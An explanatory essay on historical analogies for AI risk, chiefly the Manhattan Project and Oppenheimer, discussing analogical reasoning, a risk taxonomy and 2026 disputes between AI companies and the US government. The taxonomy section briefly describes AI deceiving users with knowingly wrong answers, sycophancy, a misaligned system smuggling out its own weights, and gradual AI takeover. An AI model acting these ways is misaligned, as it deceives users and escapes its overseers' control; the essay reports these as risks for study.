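# Historical analogies for AI risk: the Oppenheimer case and whether deliberate human harm is the main danger

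## The atomic bomb, its scientists and the terms of the argument

A historical analogy for AI risk is an argument that AI will behave like some past technology, or that people should handle it the same way, because the two share relevant features. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, lists electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials among the fifty or more things to which analysts have compared AI, and judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the rest. That comparison appears in official documents as well as in the press. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AI program like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. People who want to restrain AI use the same history when they propose an AI version of the International Atomic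 Energy Agency, the body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. Many writers also compare the heads of AI companies with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

The comparison raises two questions. One is what, if anything, people can learn about AI from the history of the bomb. The other is whether dangerous technologies in general have done most of their harm because people intended it, or through accidents, competition and side effects that people chose to tolerate.

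### From fission to the hydrogen bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that much lighter elements seemed to appear when they bombarded uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Nazi persecution to Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split, a process called fission. Fission releases energy, and by March 1939 teams in Paris and New York had found that it also releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn. Such a chain reaction might drive a power plant or a bomb, so fission was from the start a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses.

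Fear of Germany turned the discovery into a weapons program. Many of the researchers had fled fascist Europe, and according to the Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, they got money and institutional support only because of fears that the Nazis might build an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Franklin Roosevelt to secure uranium and support the research. At first this led only to a committee and $6,000, which arrived early the next year. The effort grew because of British work. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then both in Birmingham, calculated that about five kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb. In July 1941 a British government committee reported that a bomb was likely to be feasible, and that October Roosevelt authorized preliminary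 planning for a full-scale effort.

The Manhattan Project began in June 1942. Its mission, in the words of Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Project Trinity*, was to "beat the Nazis to the atomic bomb". Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, started work in April 1943. By early 1945, before the laboratory had a bomb to test, Germany's defeat had become inevitable, and the United States made Japan the target instead, according to SAH Archipedia, an encyclopedia of American architecture with an entry on the test site.

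On July 16, 1945, the laboratory exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test that Oppenheimer had named Trinity. According to the US Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*, Oppenheimer had bet ten dollars that the bomb would not work, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, to break the tension, had offered wagers on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The explosion equalled 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted. Those present felt surprise, joy and relief, and then a chill. "Now we are all sons of bitches," the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, told Oppenheimer. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9. Japan offered to surrender within days. Historians still dispute whether the bombings were necessary to end the war.

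Even before Hiroshima, many of the project's scientists had argued that atomic energy needed international control. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation*, they reasoned that any modern industrial state could eventually build a bomb if it chose to. The department's *Postscript* dates the first Soviet test to August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Wartime spying had probably saved the Soviet program only a year or two.

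That October a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer met to advise the US Atomic Energy Commission on a response. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, they recommended building more fission bombs but did not recommend pursuing a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that draws energy from fusing light nuclei. The US government pursued it anyway and tested its first in 1952. The Soviet Union followed in 1955. Meanwhile, *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (2014), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, recounts that both countries' stockpiles grew rapidly.

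In 1954, after a four-week hearing, the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The US energy secretary attributed the revocation to political motives and reversed it in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, as Whitcomb reported in *Biden admin says U.S. wrongly revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954* (2022).

### How an argument from analogy works

Writers on AI draw different lessons from this story. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why the physicists kept going, finds similar reasons among AI developers, and concludes that somebody is extremely likely to build superintelligent AI if it is technically feasible. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), by contrast, emphasizes that scientists have considerable influence over events, and with it a moral and political responsibility. Both writers draw on the same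 few years of history, so judging between them requires examining their reasoning as well as the history.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A known case, the source, resembles another case, the target, in certain respects. The source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and its support varies enormously in strength.

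In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used an argument of this form to suggest that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabited other planets. He noted that, like Earth, these planets orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because Reid claimed so little, but John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we know so little about the other properties that might matter. Mill had a point, since a moon does not make a planet habitable, and Reid's list leaves out liquid water, which helps a great deal.

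The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions that would catch this kind of failure. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack the properties that produce that feature. The causal condition may be too strict, since a strong statistical correlation can also support an inference. But it rightly emphasizes relevance, because even a long list of similarities is worth little if none of them bears on the conclusion.

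How much a difference between AI and nuclear weapons weakens the comparison also depends on the inference being drawn. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things themselves look alike, so the fact that software does not explode is no objection. A better objection is that states largely controlled risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas industry drives much more of AI. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, reports that this objection is popular. The difference matters a good deal for the conclusion that a treaty among governments could control AI, but less for the conclusion that fear of a rival will keep the builders building, because companies have rivals too.

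How close an analogy must be also depends on how much the conclusion claims. A fairly loose analogy may be enough to show that AI could do catastrophic harm and deserves attention, but showing that AI will produce an arms race like that of the 1950s requires a much closer one.

An analogy with the bomb alone rests on a single case. The alternative is to base the prediction on a reference class, a set of many past cases. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do this for the pace of AI progress in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Large sudden jumps have been rare in past technologies, so they think such jumps are unlikely in AI. They add that the record may not apply if AI research goes through a big enough change of paradigm. Using many cases therefore still requires a judgment about which differences are relevant, because someone has to choose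 which cases to count. Anyone who asks whether the harm from past technologies was mostly deliberate will face the same choice.

### Sorting risks by what drives them

Harm is deliberate when the people who used the technology aimed to cause it. *Misuse* occurs when a person uses an AI system, or any other technology, to cause harm. An *accident* is harm that nobody who built or ran the technology wanted, whether or not they were careless. *Accepted harm* falls between deliberate harm and accident. People foresee it but tolerate it for the sake of another goal, as governments did with the fallout from weapons tests. *Misalignment*, which is specific to AI, occurs when a system pursues ends that its developers did not intend. *Structural risk* arises from incentives and competition among many actors, none of whom is clearly at fault.

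Shah and colleagues use a related four-way split for AI. They sort risks by cause, and in particular by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because different causes need different defenses.

| Risk | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with attacking critical infrastructure |
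| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

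The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI system to know something, which the paper defines broadly. A system counts as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put it into words. A chatbot that agrees with its users because training rewarded agreement is misaligned in this sense. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral because nobody has told it about the funeral, it has made a mistake. The four areas can also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

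The split does not fit older technologies neatly. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use against the developer's intent. The bombing of Hiroshima was not misuse by that standard, because the government that dropped the bomb had built it for that purpose, but it was still deliberate harm. The broader definition, which covers any case where a person directed the technology to cause harm, works better for a historical comparison.

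The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment rather than ranking all four risks. It leaves mistakes out of scope because Shah and colleagues expect them to cause severe harm much less often. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though they concede that "severe" is a very high bar. They call structural risks a much bigger category, but one that a developer is badly placed to fix, since the remedies often require new norms or institutions. They think that laws, police forces and social norms have been fairly effective at preventing deliberate harm on a severe scale, and they worry that AI could upset those defenses. Much of this reasoning rests on historical claims that readers can check.

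### Why the two questions belong together

The builders of the bomb meant it to destroy, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns harm that no human wants. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, distinguished misuse from loss of control. He said the short-term risks are "mainly to do with people misusing AI" and the longer-term problem is AI systems "taking over". Nuclear weapons offer some precedent for misuse but little for a takeover, since no bomb has had aims of its own. Even for misuse, the analogy is imperfect. Gibbons points out that a nuclear weapon does its harm directly, while the harm from releasing an AI model comes later, when other people use the model maliciously.

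Deliberate destruction is only one part of nuclear history. At Trinity the biggest concern was the radioactivity that the test would release, and the Army stood ready to evacuate people living nearby. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an essay by a US lawmaker, invokes Oppenheimer in discussing both nuclear and AI dangers. The nuclear dangers include cancers from uranium mining and atmospheric testing, and close calls with nuclear war. The AI dangers include a lone attacker who uses AI to make a weapon and a military race that gets out of control. Stricter control of access might stop the attacker, but it would not have protected the uranium miners. The bomb's lessons for AI therefore depend on which of its harms one has in mind, and on whether the AI danger in question works the same way.

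Whether deliberate harm is the main danger affects what AI developers should do. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AI and human misuse of well-aligned AI both carry a risk of catastrophe, and that reducing the first risk can increase the second. A system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. That is a serious drawback if people who mean harm are the main danger, but it may be acceptable if the worst harm is more likely to come from systems pursuing ends that nobody chose.

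## What the Oppenheimer case is used to show about AI developers

People who compare AI developers with Oppenheimer draw at least four conclusions from his story, and they often run them together. Some hold that scientists build whatever interests them and think about the consequences afterwards, or that a race continues after the reason for it has gone. Others say that builders lose their say over how governments use their work, or that the bomb would have been built no matter who refused to work on it. These claims should be kept separate because evidence for one can count against another. For example, if the bomb was bound to be built, the curiosity of the physicists at Los Alamos hardly mattered.

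### From Wiener's refusal to the AI companies

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, compared his own position with that of the atomic scientists within eighteen months of Hiroshima. During the war he had worked on predicting the flight of aircraft so that guns could hit them, and AI research later grew partly out of his theory of control in animals and machines. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles, he refused, and The Atlantic printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener thought such missiles would serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. In his view, the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He resolved to withhold work of this kind because he would have no control over it once he handed it over.

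The computer scientist Bill Joy discussed the atomic scientists in a widely read essay in 2000, but comparisons between AI developers and Oppenheimer became common in 2023. In March of that year, the New York Times published a profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which he mentioned that he shared a birthday with Oppenheimer and paraphrased him as believing that technology happens because it is possible. The original remark, which Tallarita quotes, is about "the deep things in science", which people find "because it was possible to find them". The paraphrase changes the meaning considerably, because Oppenheimer was talking about scientific discovery, not building technology. A small laboratory with some luck could discover that a uranium nucleus can split, but turning that fact into a weapon took a government with a very large budget.

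That July, Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, a software company that sells to armed forces, published an essay in the same newspaper called "Our Oppenheimer Moment". He argued that American engineers should help build AI weapons because the country's adversaries would not hold back. Christopher Nolan, whose film *Oppenheimer* came out the same month, used the story as a warning. He said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their own Oppenheimer moment and were looking to the story for guidance on scientists' responsibilities. A writer in Noema worried that hostility to China in Washington would overwhelm Altman's professed belief in global cooperation, much as the politics of the McCarthy years had overwhelmed Oppenheimer's.

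Tallarita's November 2026 essay is more systematic than any of these. He lists the physicists' reasons for continuing, drawn from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and calls the list partial and probably defective. Most of the reasons concern rivals and inevitability, but the remark people most often quote as Oppenheimer's is about neither.

### Curiosity and the "technically sweet" remark

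The remark comes from the 1954 hearing over Oppenheimer's security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) dates the session to April 13. Oppenheimer testified that anyone who sees something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success.

Oppenheimer was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, when his committee advised against it, the leading design used an atomic bomb to start fusion in a small amount of fuel and relied on the reaction spreading down a long tube. Nobody had shown that this would work. In the spring of 1951, the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a quite different design that looked as though it would work. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he could not easily imagine the committee's report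 having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

Oppenheimer himself applied the remark to the first atomic bomb, so people who do the same are not misquoting him. He added that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. But he said this nine years after the bomb was made, while defending himself against a charge that he had lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. He therefore had reason to describe his earlier opposition to the hydrogen bomb as a response to a poor design.

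Opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949 was more than technical. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduced an exchange in which the government's lawyer asked whether an annex that Oppenheimer had signed stated that "a super bomb should never be produced". Oppenheimer agreed that it did, though he had also told the lawyer that the committee's opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a separate minority statement, called the weapon an evil thing in any light. These scientists were drawn to hard problems, yet they recommended leaving this one alone. However, the problem had no elegant solution at the time, and Oppenheimer's moral objection seems to have weakened once the physics improved.

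Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos and had criticized the hydrogen bomb in print in 1950, gave another explanation at the same hearing. According to Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that the new design made it very likely that such weapons were possible, and that if they were, he felt the United States should have them first and as soon as possible. Bethe was concerned about who would get the weapon first, and a good design alarmed him because it meant that the Soviet Union might find one too.

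There is better evidence that curiosity motivated work on the first bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos before the bomb was finished, recalled in a 1985 essay that he had asked colleagues why they were staying. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They strongly wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Many of them planned to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Rotblat's account closely matches what Oppenheimer described, and Rotblat was not defending himself against charges.

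Geoffrey Hinton's use of the remark is its best-known link to AI. He used to paraphrase it when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, according to a New York Times report that the San Juan Daily Star reprinted in 2023. By then he had left Google and had stopped saying it. In the same interview, Fortune (2023) reported, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He had replaced an argument from curiosity with an argument from inevitability. Curiosity may well describe how many researchers come to AI, but it explains little about the investors who pay for the computers, and researchers cannot work at the scale of today's companies without that money.

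### A race that outlived its reason

Frisch and Peierls, the physicists who first showed that a bomb was practical, wanted it as a deterrent. In their 1940 memorandum to the British government, which Tallarita quotes at length, they warned that the weapon would be practically impossible to resist. They also warned that wind would spread the radioactive material, so its users could probably not avoid killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But Germany might be developing the same weapon, and no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale, so they thought the best reply was a counter-threat with a similar bomb.

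Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, reasoned in the same way. In a passage from his 1985 essay, reprinted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he explained that he had wanted the bomb only to make sure Germany would not use one, and that he had never envisaged using it, even against the Germans. He reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and grew unhappy there, but kept working in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had given up long before. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he then decided that his presence "was no longer justified", resigned and returned to England.

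According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. The way he left may help explain why no one else did. Security officers had compiled a thick dossier that made him out to be a spy, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home (*Rotblat*, 2009). The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they never had the chance to hear his argument from him, though they might have stayed anyway.

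When fear of Germany no longer justified the project, there were other reasons to continue, and the factories had already been built. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Rotblat recalled that some colleagues stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If he remembered correctly, the scientists had joined out of fear of Germany, but at least one of the people in charge already had another use for the bomb in mind.

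The original reason for the project was also weaker than anyone working on it knew, because the German program it was racing against hardly existed. Rovelli, a theoretical physicist, points out in *The responsibility of scientists* (2026) that nothing comparable to the Manhattan Project was happening in Germany. The American effort directly employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $2 billion at the time.

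People who cite Rotblat tend to assume that this history applies to AI more clearly than it does. AI companies say that they must keep up with less careful competitors, or with China. These competitors exist and release products that anyone can test, whereas the German bomb that the Allies feared did not exist. There is also no obvious event that, like Germany's defeat, would show everyone that the reason for the work had gone. The more useful parallel is with the conditions that kept people at work in 1944. They could not check what the rival was doing, they could not freely discuss whether to stop, and the people who directed them had purposes of their own.

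The two cases also differ on deterrence. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb that its owner could hold in reserve. That reasoning might apply to AI weapons that stay under their owners' control, but it does not apply to a misaligned system, because a country gains nothing by answering somebody else's uncontrollable AI with one of its own.

### Whether the builders had a say

By the spring of 1945, the strongest doubts about using the bomb came from Chicago, where the project's Metallurgical Laboratory had run the first reactor. Its scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think about what would follow. In June, a committee of seven that was led by the physicist James Franck and included Leo Szilard sent the Secretary of War a report on the bomb's political consequences. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. If it attacked Japan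 without warning, they said, it would lose the trust of other countries, start an arms race and ruin the chance of an agreement on international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

The government did ask physicists about this proposal, including Oppenheimer. He sat with Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a scientific panel that advised the committee on atomic policy. On June 16 the four reported that they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also said that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and that scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions the bomb raised.

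Szilard tried again with a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists in Chicago had signed by July 17, the day after the Trinity test. They asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Groves held the petition back for a week, and Truman almost certainly never saw it before the bombings. Szilard had also wanted signatures from Los Alamos, but Teller declined to collect them and later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. Teller wrote to Szilard that scientists should not get a voice in how others used this dreadful thing because they had worked it out by accident.

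The scientists also disagreed about using the bomb. When Compton had 150 of the Chicago staff polled that July, 15 percent wanted the armed forces to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, which people could read as either a warning or an attack.

The claim that the builders lost their say is about half right. The government ignored the scientists who advised against a surprise attack, but it consulted Oppenheimer, and in June 1945 he recommended the course it already favored and later took. Accounts in which politicians took his creation away from him leave out this advice. He may also have helped keep a dissenting petition out of his own laboratory.

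His influence did shrink afterwards. When he met Truman that October to discuss international policy, he told him "I feel I have blood on my hands". Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, says the meeting was about as hostile as the film shows, and that Truman later called Oppenheimer a crybaby in a letter. The 1954 hearing ended his career as an adviser. The case against him included his communist associations and his lies to wartime security officers. Rhodes, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, says he lied mainly to protect his brother Frank. Other scientists were alarmed that the case also included his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared such treatment might give advice that was politically safe rather than technically valid. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists recorded similar protests from several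 universities and a letter signed by 214 scientists at one national laboratory.

Writers on AI disagree about what this history shows. Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the Manhattan Project's scientists felt impotent, with no authority to limit the technology that worried them, and that AI researchers are raising similar alarms today. Common Dreams, as the previous section noted, takes the opposite view of scientists' power. Rovelli's account suggests that both can be right about different periods. He credits scientists' public campaigning after the war with some influence on political leaders, and reports that Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged it. The scientists had somewhat more success later, when they could address voters, than in 1945, when they could write only to officials, in secret.

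### Whether somebody else would have built it

In the spring of 1941, James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, came to believe that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. He explained in a 1969 interview, which Tallarita quotes from Rhodes, that other countries would soon have the same ideas as the British, and that some country would act on them. He said he had started taking sleeping pills then and had not missed a night in the 28 years since. In 1943 he was leading the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

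Rhodes makes the argument more general. In the foreword to a later edition of his book, he denies that the physicists struck a Faustian bargain or could have hidden the machinery from the politicians and generals, because they had discovered something about how the world works. He quotes Niels Bohr's remark that knowledge is the basis of civilization, and adds that nobody can have only the benevolent kind. Teller wrote something similar to Fermi in October 1945 about the hydrogen bomb. He thought that if the weapon was possible, they could delay it by some years but could not prevent it.

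All of this is persuasive about the discovery of fission, since several countries had physicists who could have made it, but less so about the weapon. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's history for lessons about similar technologies, sets out the scientific, engineering and political requirements for building one and gives many examples of nations that failed to meet them. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* describes a counterfactual in which no war breaks out. In that scenario, no government puts large sums into fission because of the 1938 and 1939 experiments. Reactors develop slowly, first for research and then perhaps for electricity, and military interest follows at a peacetime pace.

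The Soviet bomb of 1949 shows that other states could build the weapon once the United States had done so. It owed little to spying, which seems to support the view that the bomb was inevitable, but Stalin made the project a crash program only after Hiroshima had shown him that the weapon worked and that the Americans had it. Germany's failure to build a bomb suggests that it was far from certain that any other state would have built one first in the 1940s.

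It is therefore quite plausible that somebody would eventually have built a bomb, but not that they would have done so by 1945. The timing matters because a ten-year delay would have meant that the first bomb was built in different circumstances, probably in peacetime. Teller mentioned delay as though it had little value.

The argument that superintelligence is inevitable works better for a single company than for the whole industry. Several firms are building systems of roughly similar ability, so if one stopped, it would delay superintelligence much less than an American withdrawal in 1942 would have delayed the atomic bomb. If all the firms slowed down together, the delay could be long. Tallarita recognizes that a belief in inevitability makes it pointless to ask, as he does, why anyone would build superintelligence. Inevitability is also a weak excuse for joining the work, because if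 superintelligence will arrive with or without a particular engineer, the world loses nothing when that engineer stays away, even if joining would do little harm.

Tallarita finds another reason in the history that does not involve rivals. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think this was likely to happen. Tallarita recognizes the same attitude in himself. He has worried about superintelligence since 2015, but the worry has not meaningfully affected his life choices.

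### Builders and the state in 2026

Many people object to the Oppenheimer comparison because AI belongs to private companies. A commentator in the South China Morning Post makes this point about an American program that uses resources from both the Department of Energy and technology companies. In the 1940s the government owned the project and private contractors served it, whereas now, in the commentator's words, America is "a mere tenant". If that is right, AI developers should have much more say over how their work is used than Szilard had, an expectation that events in 2026 tested.

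Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to a $200 million contract they signed in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The dispute became public in February 2026. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against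 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. It used an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal grounds. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation, then ruled it unlawful in late August. She wrote that the government could not impose sweeping penalties based mainly on the company's criticism of its views. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*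 (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

Unlike Szilard, who could not have sued anybody, Anthropic could refuse in public, argue before a judge and win part of its case without giving up its two conditions. To that extent the objection is sound, but the company controlled only its own product. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that even under the March injunction the department remained free to find other contractors. MeriTalk cites the department's chief technology officer as saying that its move away from Anthropic's tools was about two-thirds complete by June. A supplier's refusal changes what an army does only if the army cannot replace the supplier or the other suppliers also refuse, as the employees who signed the February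 letter evidently understood.

Torenberg, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks that the builders should not have this kind of say. He imagines a private company that has invented the atomic bomb in 1945 and offers it to Truman with a switch that disables it near cities, while keeping an unrestricted arsenal for itself. If AI really is as powerful as Anthropic believes, he argues, the company is claiming the same privilege, and critics of the government have to explain why anyone else deserves that power. This is a fair question, and builders losing their say is not always a misfortune, since nobody elected Oppenheimer either. But the example assumes that Truman has no other supplier, whereas Anthropic had declined to sell its product for two uses, and that product has competitors. An elected government's right to decide how it fights also does not obviously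 include a right to any company's help on any terms.

Gibbons also questions who corresponds to whom in the analogy. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The heads of AI companies also act alone when they choose to release a model, and that decision could eventually harm millions of people. On that view, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resemble Truman at least as much as Oppenheimer, and their employees resemble the scientists in Chicago.

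On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Kahn (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States. It would also have covered some of Anthropic's staff, so the company shut off both models for everyone. After 18 days the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of a new model.

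The outcome shows that private ownership can both help and hinder a developer in resisting the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. The company was valued at $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A $200 million contract was small by comparison, which made it easier to defy the Pentagon in February. An order that could shut off its main products at any time was much harder to withstand. The physicists of 1945 had no revenue to protect, so the government had one less way to pressure them.

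A month later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to do more. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they warned that AI systems might take over AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and there were soon more than 1,200. The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

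The open letter from AI lab employees resembles the Szilard petition on the surface, but the differences favor the modern signatories. They published their appeal, many of their bosses joined them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories were still a small minority of staff, about 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, by one count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. Nate Soares, who works at a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, thought it badly understated the danger.

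The signatories, though, describe a different kind of powerlessness from Szilard's. He wanted the government to hold back a weapon that it controlled, whereas they work for companies that control the technology themselves, and they say that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the same way. AI developers have kept more influence over decisions about their technology than the atomic scientists did, and many of them are asking the state to take some of it away because they cannot use it separately. This is a structural risk in the sense used in the previous section, and the story of Oppenheimer and Truman is a poor guide to it.

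### Why developers might like the comparison

An executive who invokes Oppenheimer confesses responsibility for a danger but also claims that the product is powerful. If AI is the new atomic bomb, the company that makes it is among the most important in the world, and investors and governments should treat it accordingly. Muldowney's *AI apocalypse now?* (2026) reports the suspicion that AI companies spread fear to shape the rules for their own industry, or to sell protection against a danger they have inflated. It adds that talk of a spectacular future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Oppenheimer's contemporaries also noticed that guilt could be a way of boasting. John von Neumann, who had worked with him at Los Alamos, reportedly said that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

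The suspicion is reasonable, but the comparison may still be accurate, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for profit. The suspicion also fits some people who make the comparison much better than others. Hinton issued his warnings after leaving Google, and Rotblat gave up exciting physics work on the Manhattan Project and became the subject of a spy dossier as a result. Amodei and Altman both called for a slowdown in September 2026 but still run their companies. Their calls would be more convincing if they had made a sacrifice that their competitors had not.

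In August 2023, the physicist Michael Nielsen spoke before a private screening of *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many people who work on AI. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen 2023) gives a less flattering example of why people do this work. It describes his meeting with a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the person answered, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car", and did not mention curiosity, a rival or scientific progress.

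## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

AI developers could closely resemble the physicists of Los Alamos even if AI had little in common with the bomb. Proposals to govern AI like nuclear weapons also depend on some similarity between the technologies, because they borrow treaties, inspection systems and theories of deterrence that were developed for uranium and missiles and may not work for software.

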